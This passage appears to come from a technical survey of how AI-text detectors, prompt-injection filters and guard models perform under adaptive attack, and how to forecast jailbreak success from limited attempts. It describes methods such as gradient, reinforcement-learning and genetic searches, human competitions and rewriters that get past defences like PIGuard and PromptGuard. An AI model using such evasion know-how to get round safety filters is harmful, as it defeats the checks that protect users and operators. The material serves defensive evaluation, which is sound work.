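Suppose a turn of phrase appears in 55% of machine texts and 45% of human texts, and nothing else distinguishes them. TV is then 0.1. A detector that sees one text and flags at random just enough of those with the phrase to keep false alarms at 1% catches about 1.2% of machine texts. (Its AUROC is 0.55, which is below the ceiling of 0.595. The bound does not guarantee that any detector can reach it.)

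With 100 independent texts from one account, the detector can count how many contain the phrase. The count averages 55 for accounts run by a machine and 45 for accounts run by a person. Flagging accounts with a count of at least 57 detects about 38% of the machine-run accounts, with a false-alarm rate of about 1%. With 500 texts per account, the detector can catch about 98% at the same false-alarm rate.

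Chakraborty and colleagues give the number of texts needed for an AUROC of ε as

n = Ω((1/TV²) × log(1/(1 − ε)))

where Ω means that n grows at least in proportion to the expression in brackets. By this formula, a rewriter that halves TV makes the detector need about four times as many texts. Only a TV of exactly zero makes detection impossible.

Their experiments support this. The AUROC of a simple trained detector rose from 73% to 97% when it was given two independent texts instead of one. Paraphrasing lowered the performance of one of OpenAI's detectors by about 15%, but the detector still did better on longer passages. They also estimated that the best possible AUROC rose from 58% with single words to 97% with six-word sequences. The 97% figure may be too high, because most six-word sequences occur only once in a small sample, so they can separate two collections even if both come from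 the same source.

The two results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions. The pessimistic conclusion assumes that the detector judges one text at a time and that better models or rewriters will make TV small. The reply assumes that all n texts come from the same source, that they are at least partly independent, and that the best possible detector is available. That detector needs the probability that a human would produce each text and the probability that a machine would, which no real detector has.

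Independence is the hardest condition to meet within one document. Sentences on the same topic by the same writer resemble one another, so each adds less evidence than a separate text would. Chakraborty and colleagues extended their proof to dependent samples and found that the number needed for detection rises with the strength of the dependence. Doubling the length of an essay therefore provides more evidence, but less than twice as much.

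### Accusing one student

A teacher usually has to judge one student from one essay. Suppose 100 of 1,000 essays are machine-written and the detector has a false-alarm rate of 1%. If it catches 45% of machine texts, the mean for unaltered texts in the StealthRL study, it flags 45 machine-written essays and 9 human ones, so one in six flagged students is innocent. If all 100 cheating students use a rewriter that lowers the detection rate to 2.4%, the detector flags two or three of their essays and the same 9 human ones, so almost four in five flagged students are innocent.

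The 1% false-alarm rate is itself uncertain, because researchers measure it on a particular collection of human texts. Sadasivan and colleagues cite evidence that some trained detectors fail on human writing unlike their training examples, and a student's essays may well be unlike those examples. A student whose style resembles machine writing may also trigger repeated false alarms, so several flagged essays from one student are not independent evidence. Pooling a student's essays is also a problem because the student may have written some and generated others.

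Sadasivan and colleagues showed that even a watermark can be forged, because an outsider can learn enough of its pattern to write text that the detector attributes to the model. A flag can justify a closer look, such as asking the writer about the essay or checking its drafts, but the tests don't support treating it as proof that a model wrote the text.

### Estimating the share in a large collection

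An analyst can estimate how much of a large collection is machine-written without classifying every text correctly. If they know the detector's error rates, they can correct the share of texts it flags using the same formula as for an automatic judge.

Suppose 10% of 10,000 documents are machine-written, and the detector again catches 45% of them at a 1% false-alarm rate. It flags 540 documents, or 5.4%, and the formula gives (5.4 − 1) / (45 − 1) = 10%.

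If a rewriter has altered every machine-written document and lowered the detection rate to 2.4%, the detector flags only 114 documents. An analyst who still assumes a detection rate of 45% will estimate that 0.3% of the documents are machine-written. Knowing the new detection rate would in principle correct the estimate to 10%, but if the analyst also believed that the false-alarm rate was 1.1% instead of 1%, the estimate would be about 3%.

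Using more documents reduces random error but does not correct an error in the assumed detection rate. The reply by Chakraborty and colleagues also does not apply directly, because it concerns collections that are entirely human-written or entirely machine-written. If 10% of the texts in a collection are machine-written, the total variation distance (TV) from human writing, per text, is a tenth of what it would be if all of them were. By their formula, showing that the collection contains any machine-written text could then take about a hundred times as many documents. If only some writers disguise their machine-written text, an estimate based on the detection rate for unaltered text will mostly count the undisguised texts.

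## Tests of safety and prompt-injection filters

A person usually decides what to do with the result from a detector of machine-written text. A guard model or prompt-injection detector instead acts automatically as one part of a larger system. An attacker tries to get past it to obtain a desired answer or action from the language model.

### Getting past the filter and causing harm

An agent is a language model that uses tools such as email or a web browser. A filter in an agent can check the user's request, the model's answer, and each page or document that a tool returns. When a filter flags a text, the system usually withholds it or replaces it with a standard refusal.

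*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026), a set of tests for prompt-injection detectors, counts an attack as successful if the detector classifies it as harmless. It leaves out what happens next, because that depends on the language model and the application. This is a sensible way to test a filter by itself, and it can measure false alarms as well as misses. But an attacker gains nothing from a text that passes the filter if the model ignores it.

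Multiplying the filter's failure rate by the model's gives the system's failure rate only if the two fail independently. Suppose a filter passes 30 of 100 attack texts, and a model with no filter follows the instructions in 20 of the same 100. If the failures were independent, about 6 texts would defeat both. The true number could be 0, if the model follows only blunt instructions that the filter blocks, or 20, if the filter passes every text that the model follows. An adaptive attack on the whole system searches for texts that defeat both.

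A resistant model can also make a useless filter look effective. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a standard fixed attack on an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in only 0.3% of cases with no defence. With almost any filter added, the attack's success rate would still have been near zero. A filter's result within a system therefore means little unless the attack's success rate on the same system without the filter is also reported.

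### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) is the most extensive comparison of static and adaptive results. The researchers attacked twelve published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Some of the defences address prompt injection, and others address jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get a model to help with something it should refuse. Only four of the twelve are filters, but the other eight show that the problem is not limited to filters.

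| Type of defence | Defences and success rates under adaptive attack |
|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the model's prompt | Spotlighting 99%, Prompt Sandwiching 95%, RPO 98% |
| Training the model on attacks | Circuit Breakers 100%, StruQ 100%, MetaSecAlign 96% |
| Separate filter | PromptGuard 94%, Protect AI 90%, Model Armor 90%, PIGuard 71% |
| Hidden check that the attacker is assumed not to know | Data Sentinel 100%, MELON 95% |

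Nasr and colleagues used four types of attack. The first followed the gradient, and the second used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write attacks. The third was a genetic search in which a language model rewrote earlier attempts. The fourth was a public competition with more than 500 participants. The researchers didn't test any defence against all four types, but chose the attacks they thought most likely to work against each defence.

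The rates are not a ranking of the defences, because Nasr and colleagues mostly kept the test that each defence's developers had used, so the tasks, models and definitions of success differ from row to row. They also assumed an attacker with large amounts of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. The 95% for MELON comes from a search given a full description of the defence; without that description, the search reached 76%.

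Nasr and colleagues did not test defences in which an agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text, so that planted instructions cannot change the plan. They left these out because their attack would have been certain to fail in most of the chosen scenarios, but they note that such designs suit only a limited range of tasks. The study is strong evidence against the twelve defences and against the way their developers had tested them, but it does not show that every possible defence fails.

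### The four detectors

Three of the four detectors (Protect AI's, PromptGuard and PIGuard) are small BERT-style classifiers trained on mixtures of harmless text and known attacks. The fourth, Model Armor, is a proprietary Google service.

Nasr and colleagues tested all four detectors on AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which an agent carries out simulated office, chat and travel tasks. Each case pairs a user's legitimate request with an action that an attacker wants. The attack succeeds if the agent performs that action, so the attacker's text has to pass the detector and also work on the model behind it. The search could make up to 800 queries on each of the 80 cases. It received the detector's confidence score and decision as well as the agent's response, which is more than most outsiders would get from a deployed filter.

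The table shows the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's language model. The last column gives the share of ordinary user tasks that the agent completed.

| Detector | ASR, fixed attack | ASR, adaptive search | Median queries to first success | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
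| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

(The paper's text puts the first three detectors above 90%, but two of them stand at exactly 90% in its detailed results.)

PIGuard shows most clearly how a static test can mislead. It stopped the fixed attack every time, but the search defeated it in 71% of cases. With PromptGuard and Model Armor, even the fixed attack succeeded almost as often as it did against the undefended agent. A static test that included the undefended agent for comparison would have been enough to reveal their weakness here.

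PIGuard offered some protection. Across four language models, the search succeeded in 49% to 71% of cases with PIGuard and in 75% to 100% without it, a reduction of 26 to 39 percentage points. The search also took more queries with PIGuard, and the median query counts understate the increase because they exclude failed searches.

But PIGuard nearly halved the number of ordinary tasks that the agent completed. A filter that removes a lot of harmless content will remove some attacks too. Nasr and colleagues doubt whether the remaining resistance would last if an operator raised the threshold to get an acceptable false-alarm rate.

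Small differences between the rates mean little, because with 80 cases a rate of 71% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. When the agent used GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded more often with Protect AI's detector (81%) than with no detector (75%). This may be due to chance, or it may have happened because Nasr and colleagues excluded some attack tasks that this detector made impossible.

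Many of the successful texts did not look harmful, which limits any classifier that judges texts in isolation. A sentence asking the reader to forward an invoice is routine from a colleague but may be an attack from a stranger. A detector that receives only the sentence has to treat both cases alike, so if it flags the attack, it also blocks ordinary work. Combining several detectors does not supply the missing context, and Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks also got past combinations.

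They still consider detectors useful as one layer of a defence, because detectors are easy to add and stop some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. In the table, Protect AI's detector halved the success rate of the fixed attack.

### People against the search

In the competition, participants wrote attack texts one at a time for a share of $20,000 in prizes. They could see the agent's reasoning and actions and whether each attempt succeeded, but they were not told which defences were in place.

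Nasr and colleagues compared human participants with the genetic search on 29 scenarios that both had attempted. Each scenario combined one pair of tasks with a defence and a language model. The search succeeded in 20 of them (69%) within 800 queries. In every scenario, at least one participant succeeded.

The participants' 100% counts a scenario as broken if any one of up to several hundred people broke it, while the search ran only once on each. The comparison therefore does not show that a typical participant was better than the search. Results varied widely between runs, so Nasr and colleagues expect repeated runs would have raised the search's rate considerably. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

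In the comparison, people found failures that one run of a strong automated search had missed. A filter that survives such a run may therefore still have weaknesses that a determined person could find. Gray Swan reports that participants in its larger prompt-injection competition, which had over 272,000 attempts, succeeded against every model.

The results look very different when measured by the share of individual submissions that succeeded. With Protect AI's detector, that share ranged from 0.0% to 32.5%, depending on the language model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% of submissions succeeded when PromptGuard was used, compared with 9.3% when there was no detector. This difference does not show that PromptGuard helped the attackers, because the competition rewarded shorter versions of texts that already worked, so a few people who kept refining a successful text could raise the share a great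 deal.

### Why known attacks make an easy test

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025), published a month after the study of twelve defences, tested ten guard models on a fixed set of 1,445 prompts. Each model classified every prompt once, and no search adapted the prompts to the model. Of the prompts, 1,300 came from public collections and 145 were new.

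Qwen3Guard-8B, a guard model from Alibaba, had the highest overall accuracy, at 85.3%. But it classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly and only 33.8% of the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, an IBM model with much lower overall accuracy, had a smaller gap, with 56.2% correct on the public prompts and 49.7% on the new ones.

These accuracy figures count harmless prompts as well as harmful ones, and the two sets had different proportions of each. Young's totals imply that 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. A guard model that rarely flags anything will therefore score lower on the new set even if it detects the same share of harmful prompts.

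The accuracy of Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B fell from 51.1% on the public prompts to 24.8% on the new ones, but nearly all of that fall came from the change in the mix of harmful and harmless prompts. The totals imply that it caught 21% or 22% of the harmful public prompts and between 19% and 27% of the harmful new ones. By the same calculation, Qwen3Guard did get worse at detecting harmful prompts, with its detection rate falling from about 90% to between 29% and 36%.

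The cause of that drop is less certain. Young suspects that some public prompts were in the model's training data but acknowledges that the test cannot prove it. The new prompts were also less explicit than the public ones, and Young wrote them in styles expected to succeed, so they may have been harder. The figures for the new set have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, far too small to explain the drop.

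In 11% to 14% of their responses, two of the guard models also answered the prompt instead of classifying it, a failure that a detection rate does not capture. Some of those answers contained the harmful material that the guard was supposed to block. That material can reach the user only if the system passes on more than the guard's verdict.

Training on known attacks can produce a high score on a fixed test set even if no test prompt appears in the training data. Suppose a developer trains a toy detector on 1,000 known attacks, 950 of which contain the word "override", which is rare in harmless texts. The detector learns to give that word a large weight. It then catches about 95% of the attacks in a test set from the same collection, but hardly any attacks that express the same instruction in other words. If the developer adds some of those to the training data, the detector learns their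 wording too, and an attacker who can test new texts against it switches to another wording.

The study of twelve defences includes a close comparison of this kind, although it tests a language model rather than a filter. MetaSecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained further to resist prompt injection. On AgentDojo, a fixed attack succeeded in 35% of cases against the original model and 5% against MetaSecAlign. Adaptive search succeeded in 100% of cases against the original and 96% against MetaSecAlign. The training raised the median number of queries from 14 to 37, so it slowed the search but prevented very few of the successes.

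False alarms show a similar pattern. One detector that Shire and Kim tested had an F1 score above 0.98 on ordinary test data but wrongly flagged about a third of a set of harmless texts on security topics. The F1 score combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct, and a perfect detector scores 1. Adding harmless lookalikes to the training data nearly eliminated false alarms on texts the researchers had written in the same style, but most of the false alarms on texts from public collections remained.

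Shire and Kim chose these texts to provoke false alarms, so the rates are not estimates for everyday use. None of the three detectors they trained had a threshold that gave both an F1 score of at least 0.95 and a false-alarm rate of 10% or less on the public texts.

Nasr and colleagues cite research on images in which training against attacks produced real robustness only when developers kept generating new attacks against the current version of the model. Even then, the robustness covered only the kinds of attack used in training. *WARD* (2026) applies this idea to a guard for agents that browse the web. A search finds texts that get past the current guard, the developers train the guard on them, and the search starts again on the new version. The paper reports near-perfect detection on four outside collections of attacks. Those collections are fixed, so the result cannot show how well the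 finished guard would withstand a new search designed by someone else.

### One filter, several success rates

Ma and colleagues also tested PIGuard, with a much smaller search. A language model wrote six new attack texts for each target, and the only feedback was how often each one succeeded. With an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard stopped the fixed attack completely, but the adaptive attack succeeded in 28.0% of cases. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the success rate rose only from 0% to 4.6%.

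The attack's success also depended on the user's request. On GPT-4o-mini, the adaptive attack got past PIGuard in 17.3% of cases when the user had specified the action and all its details, and in 54.2% when the user had told the agent to do whatever a document asked, such as completing the tasks on a to-do list. When the agent is supposed to take instructions from the document, a planted task can look like ordinary content, which makes it harder for the filter to recognise.

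Adaptive search has defeated PIGuard in between 4.6% and 71% of cases, depending on the language model, the tasks, the feedback and the budget. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks had success rates of up to 50.0% against a group of defences that includes PIGuard, all of which had low rates on fixed attacks. But it tested the fixed attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 cases that it describes as vulnerable, so some of the increase must come from that selection rather than from adaptation.

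Adaptive attacks do not always do much better than static ones. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) reports that its defence withstood 94% of static attacks and 87% of adaptive ones. The sample was small, and the confidence interval for the adaptive figure runs from 70% to 95%, so the test could not establish whether adapting the attacks helped.

Some defences have resisted attacks better because they don't have to recognise every attack. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 adaptive attacks on nine set-ups in which a model held secrets. The only one that leaked nothing, in 15,000 attacks, was a filter in ordinary application code that checked the model's answers before the user received them. Such a filter can look for particular secrets in the output, while a prompt-injection detector has to recognise a harmful instruction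 in any wording.

In the tests by Ma and colleagues, two systems that track where information comes from, CaMeL and ROPE, also largely withstood the attack. They limit what untrusted text can cause an agent to do, so they can work without recognising an attack if their rules are written correctly. CaMeL reduced the agent's ability to complete ordinary tasks more than any other defence on four of the five models. ROPE reduced it much less, but some of the researchers who ran the tests also helped develop ROPE.

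All these results also depend on how good the search was. *Claudini* (2026) reports that search algorithms written by AI agents raised the measured attack success rate on an unchanged guard model from under 50% to as much as 80%. The lower figure therefore partly reflected the limits of the earlier searches. A filter that did well in an old test needs retesting when better searches appear, even if the filter has not changed.

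## Estimating risk from a limited number of attempts

Testers can often make only a few hundred attempts on a target, while attackers can automate thousands. Even if the target and the attack stay the same, testers have to estimate the success rate for thousands of attempts from the results of a few hundred.

### When every attempt fails

The simplest estimate assumes that attempts are independent and that each has the same chance of success, p. For a classifier with fixed parameters, each attempt must use a newly generated version of the text, because resubmitting the same version produces the same decision. A language model, however, usually chooses its words with some randomness, so the same request can fail once and succeed later.

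One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so N attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose a tester makes 300 attempts and none succeeds. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which 300 failures in a row would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

The true chance may be much lower, or zero. But if it is at the upper limit, the probability of at least one success in another 300 attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^300 = 1 − 0.05 = 95%. So a test with no successes doesn't rule out that an equally long attack would very probably break the target.

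If N independent attempts produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the general form. A tester needs ln(1/η)/ε queries to have a probability of at least 1 − η of seeing a failure that occurs with probability ε per query. For a 95% chance, that is about 300 queries for a failure that occurs once in 100, and about 30,000 for one that occurs once in 10,000.

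A tester with access to a language model's internals can estimate the risk from fewer samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, in which harmful outputs are common. The method weights each harmful output by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. If half of the unsafe version's outputs are harmful and their average weight is 0.0002, the estimated probability of a harmful output from the original model is 0.0001. The paper reports estimating probabilities of about that size from 500 samples.

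Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show how little a single round of attempts can reveal. They put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, an older open model, without any attack, and none succeeded. When they sampled 100 answers to each request, a language model acting as judge counted a success on half of the requests. A chance of about 0.7% per attempt would explain both results. (Some of the answers were incoherent or unrelated to the request, so the true share may be lower.)

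### Why the average success rate is not enough

The 0.7% figure is the same for every request, but some requests are much easier to get answered than others. Suppose two spam filters each let through 1% of first attempts. With filter A, every message has a 1% chance of passing on each attempt. With filter B, one message in 100 always passes and the others never do. After 100 attempts per message, 63% of messages have passed filter A at least once, but only 1% have passed filter B. Both filters have the same single-attempt rate, ASR@1, so ASR@100 cannot be calculated from ASR@1 alone.

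*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) uses differences in how easily items break to explain a puzzle in earlier experiments. For a single item, the chance that every attempt has failed decays exponentially, shrinking by the same factor with each new attempt. Across a whole test set, however, the share of unbroken items often falls much more slowly, roughly as a power of the number of attempts, because the easy items break first and the hard ones remain.

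The average success rate provably follows a power law when the distribution of success chances across items also follows a power law near zero, because enough very hard items then remain however many attempts are made. Under mild conditions, the converse also holds. One model in the data, Llama 3 8B, had no such group of very hard items. Every harmful request in the test set succeeded within the allowed number of attempts, and the average success rate rose faster than a power law.

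### A model of how items differ

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this idea into a forecasting method called SABER. They assume that each item has its own chance of success per attempt, θ, and that these chances follow a Beta distribution. This is a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 whose height at θ is proportional to

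θ^(α − 1) × (1 − θ)^(β − 1)

The mean of θ is α/(α + β), which is also ASR@1. When α is below 1, the probability density of θ rises steeply as θ approaches zero, which means that many items are very hard to break.

An item with chance θ survives N attempts with probability (1 − θ)^N. Averaging this over the Beta distribution gives the share of items that are still unbroken:

1 − ASR@N = β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + N − 1)/(α + β + N − 1)

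Each factor is the share of the remaining items that survive one more attempt. After j failures, the next attempt on a remaining item succeeds with an average probability of α/(α + β + j). This probability falls as j grows because the easier items have already dropped out, although no individual item has become harder.

Feng and colleagues used α = 0.4 and β = 4 in a simulation. With these values, the average chance of success on the first attempt is 0.4/4.4, or about 9%. The table compares this case with one in which every item has the same 9% chance.

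| Attempts per item | ASR if all items have the same chance | ASR under the Beta model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 61% | 41% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 74% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 89% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 96% |

Among items that survive the first 100 attempts, the next attempt succeeds about 0.4% of the time on average. Assuming that all items have the same chance of being broken on each attempt would therefore greatly overstate the attacker's progress between the tenth and the hundredth attempt. It would also hide that attempts beyond the hundredth still help.

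For large N, the model simplifies to

1 − ASR@N ≈ C × N^(−α)

where C depends only on α and β and is about 1.7 in this example. Ten times as many attempts multiply the unbroken share by 10^(−0.4), or about 0.4. A smaller α means slower progress for the attacker. (One passage in the paper states the opposite, but it contradicts the formula.)

### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

If we make 100 attempts on each item and take the share that succeed as the item's true chance, our forecast for ASR@1000 will be hardly higher than ASR@100. An item that breaks once in those 100 attempts has an estimated chance of 1%, so we would predict that it almost certainly breaks within 1,000, but we would predict that an item with no successes never breaks. In the example above, the forecast would be about 74%, when the true figure is 89%.

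Feng and colleagues instead find the α and β that make the observed numbers of successes most probable. They then start from the measured rate at n attempts and extend it:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

In the example, this gives 1 − 0.264 × 0.1^0.4, or about 89%.

To test the method, they made 10,000 attempts on each of 159 harmful requests, for 12 combinations of attack, language model and judge. They then predicted ASR@1000 from 100 of those attempts per request. The predictions were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. (These are the figures in the abstract, and they match the detailed results. The introduction gives the first as 1.25.)

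The largest error was about 6 percentage points, with a predicted rate of 82.5% and an actual rate of 88.6%. Nine of the 12 predictions were too low, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their method tends to underestimate. Developers who rely on such forecasts will therefore be overconfident more often than they are overcautious.

The test conditions also favoured the forecast. The 100 attempts came from the same pool as the 10,000, with the same requests, attack, model and judge, so the test checked only whether the forecast holds for more attempts of the same kind. The actual rates also include any attempts that the judges wrongly counted as successes.

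Even so, such a forecast can prevent a wrong conclusion about which attack is more dangerous. Against GPT-4.1-mini, the fitted models imply that a trained attack succeeded on about 27% of first attempts and random changes to the text on about 15%. The random changes overtook the trained attack by the fifteenth attempt, and at 1,000 attempts they had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the trained attack.

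Nguyen and colleagues found an even larger reversal on the older model Vicuna. An attack that repeatedly rewrote the request beat a fixed template by 32 percentage points when it could generate up to 25 answers and the template could generate one. When each could generate up to five, the rewriting attack trailed by 50 points. The second comparison also reduced the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole difference.

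Testers with a fixed number of attempts have to decide how many to make on each item. In a simulation with 10,000 attempts, Feng and colleagues estimated α most precisely by making about 10 attempts on each of 1,000 items. Testing more items gives a better estimate of how chances vary across items, while making more attempts per item gives more information about the hardest ones. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) also use a Beta distribution in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, but they allocate more attempts to harder items.

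### Items that may never break

The Beta model implies that every item eventually breaks, because it gives no item exactly zero chance of breaking. Real systems may have items that an attack can never break, for instance because a filter blocks every version the attack can produce. Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which a share π of the items is unbreakable, so ASR@N levels off at 1 − π.

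The hard part is estimating π. An item with a one in 10,000 chance of being broken on each attempt survives 100 attempts 99% of the time, so those attempts can hardly distinguish it from an item that can't be broken. If 26% of items are unbroken after 100 attempts, the share broken might stay at 74% or climb toward 100% with more attempts, and the data may fit both predictions about equally well.

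The standard model did not always fit. Feng and colleagues found that 9 of the 12 combinations were consistent with a Beta distribution, one was marginal and two were not. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) later applied the method to a different attack and found that many items never broke in 100 attempts, while others broke on nearly every one. A single Beta distribution could not represent this, even with an added group of unbreakable items.

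### One success or success every time

Under ASR@N, an attack counts as successful if at least one of N attempts succeeds. This suits an attacker who needs only one answer or leaked secret and can ignore the failures. An attacker who can try only once, or who risks losing an account after a failure, needs an attack that works nearly every time.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that all k attempts succeed is p^k. An attack with p = 0.5 has a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, but a 0.1% chance of succeeding all ten times. Under the Beta model with α = 0.4 and β = 4, about 41% of items break at least once in ten attempts, and about 0.02% break on all ten.

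Against a fixed classifier, the two standards can apply to different stages of the same attack. A spammer's search may be unreliable, taking hundreds of attempts to find a version that passes, but the filter will then pass every identical copy until the operator changes it.

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) studied the repeatability of four attacks on five open language models. They measured success under two standards, one requiring a single harmful verdict from an automatic judge and the other requiring ten out of ten. The stricter standard lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points. For the most successful attack, the rate fell from 96% to 80%.

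The drop disappeared when they removed the randomness from the judge's verdicts, and they attribute it entirely to that randomness. The drop therefore shows that a single verdict is unreliable, but it shows little about how often the attack itself works when repeated. For one attack, increasing the judge's randomness from none to the highest setting tested lowered the ten-out-of-ten success rate from 86% to 32%.

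The sample size is also unclear. One part of the paper refers to 10 prompts and another to 1,000, with five runs per prompt. The rates quoted in the text are all multiples of 2%, which fits 10 prompts, or 50 runs in total. With 50 runs, a rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, even if the runs are independent.

Setting a language model's randomness to zero does not guarantee repeatable answers. Monteuuis and colleagues sent each of 20 harmless prompts ten times to two commercial models at that setting. They report that 98.5% of answers from Claude Haiku 4.5 matched exactly, but only 58.5% of those from Claude Sonnet 4.6.

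### Forecasting the worst of many queries

A service that handles millions of different queries faces another kind of risk. No single query may be likely to cause a failure, but together they can make one almost certain. If query i causes a failure with probability pᵢ, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If a million queries each have an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 63%. In practice, much of the risk often comes from a few unusually dangerous queries, which a small test will probably miss.

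Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how likely the worst query in a large deployment is to produce an unwanted behaviour. They measure this probability for each test query, even when it is tiny, and extrapolate from the ten highest values using extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Their method assumes that −log P(n) is a power of n, where P(n) is the probability threshold that only one query in n exceeds.

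Suppose that one query in 100 has at least a 1 in 10³ chance of causing a failure, and one query in 1,000 has at least a 1 in 10² chance. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 3 to 2. If it falls by a third again with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries, one query in 10,000 will have at least a 1 in 10^1.33 chance, or about 1 in 22, and one in 100,000 will have at least about a 1 in 8 chance. Testers can therefore use 1,000 queries to estimate the risk of a serious failure before anyone has seen one.

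Jones and colleagues tested whether a small set of queries can predict the risk in a much larger set, using up to 100,000 generated queries about each of 19 dangerous substances. In most experiments, they measured the probability that the model would give one particular harmful answer, because this takes much less computation than sampling many answers and judging them. When they used 900 queries to predict the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sizes they tested for this measure, 72% of forecasts were that accurate.

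The average error across those sizes was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. The probabilities were mostly tiny, so even these errors were small in absolute terms. About a third of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted one curve to all the queries.

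In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled many answers per query and checked them for useful content. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. These results support using the forecasts as an early warning but not as a precise estimate of risk.

### When extrapolation fails

Both forecasting methods assume that later attempts will resemble earlier ones. This assumption doesn't hold for adaptive searches, which use the results of failed attempts to choose later ones. In the film-review example, the first ten queries all returned "positive" and the eleventh evaded the classifier. Ten independent failures would give an upper limit of 26% on the chance of success per attempt, but the search was certain to succeed on the next query. If a search with no randomness fails completely, running it again on an unchanged classifier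 will only repeat the failure.

The formulas can still apply if the tester treats each complete search as one attempt and starts every search independently, with a new random seed. Ten failed searches of 800 queries each then count as ten attempts, not 8,000, and the upper limit on the chance that another search succeeds is 26%.

An upper limit on success rate calculated from one attack's results applies only to that attack. In the study of twelve defences, the fixed attack on the prompt-injection detector PIGuard never succeeded. If it ran on the same 80 cases as the adaptive search, the 95% upper limit on its success rate was about 3.7%. The adaptive search succeeded in 71% of cases.

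Feng and colleagues warn that their fitted values of α and β describe only one set of requests and one combination of attack, model and judge. A model update, a new filter or a different randomness setting can change the attack's chance of success on every request. An operator who blocks accounts after repeated failures may also stop an attacker long before the thousandth attempt.

Failures that a test never triggers are the hardest to forecast. Suppose an abuse filter misses every abusive message in one dialect. The test messages are drawn from a source where one in 100,000 is in that dialect, so a test of 1,000 messages has a 99% chance of containing none. If the operator then deploys the filter in a region where 10% of abusive messages are in the dialect, it will miss that 10%, even if the test found no problem.

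Srivastava proved that no statistical method can reliably correct for this by using only the filter's outputs on such a test. If a trigger has probability ε in the test and δ in deployment, then for some systems any estimate of the deployment risk from m test queries will have an average error of at least

(δ × L/4) × (1 − ε)^m

where L is the difference in average loss between inputs with the trigger and inputs without it. In the dialect example, with L = 1, this is about 2.5 percentage points. The result compares two systems that behave identically on everything except the trigger, so a test without the trigger cannot tell them apart.

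Choosing queries adaptively does not always help. If the triggering inputs are scattered unpredictably and make up a share ε of all inputs, m queries have at most an m × ε chance of finding one. For ε = 1/100,000 and 1,000 queries, that is 1%. This is a worst case, and a search can do much better when the scores of nearby inputs help locate a failure, as they often do with ordinary text classifiers.

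Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from past traffic or a small trial release, so that the test queries resemble those in deployment. This would help with the dialect if the trial included people in the new region. It would not represent attackers who change their queries in response to the system, and Jones and colleagues did not test their forecasts against such attackers.

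## Proving that no attack exists within stated limits

A certificate is a proof that no change to a text within stated limits alters the classifier's decision. It covers even changes that nobody has tried, whereas forecasts from past attempts apply only to attacks like those that testers have tried.

### Upper and lower bounds on robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of texts that a classifier labels correctly under every allowed change. Suppose a classifier labels 920 of 1,000 texts correctly. A search finds allowed changes that make it mislabel 300 of these, and certificates prove that no such change exists for another 450.

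| Texts | Number | Robust? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before any change | 80 | No |
| Search found an evading version | 300 | No |
| Certificate | 450 | Yes |
| Neither | 170 | Unknown |

Between 450 and 620 of the texts are robust, so robust accuracy lies between 45% and 62%. A study that ran only the search would report 62% accuracy under attack, which is the upper bound on robust accuracy. The two bounds can be combined only if they refer to the same classifier and the same allowed changes.

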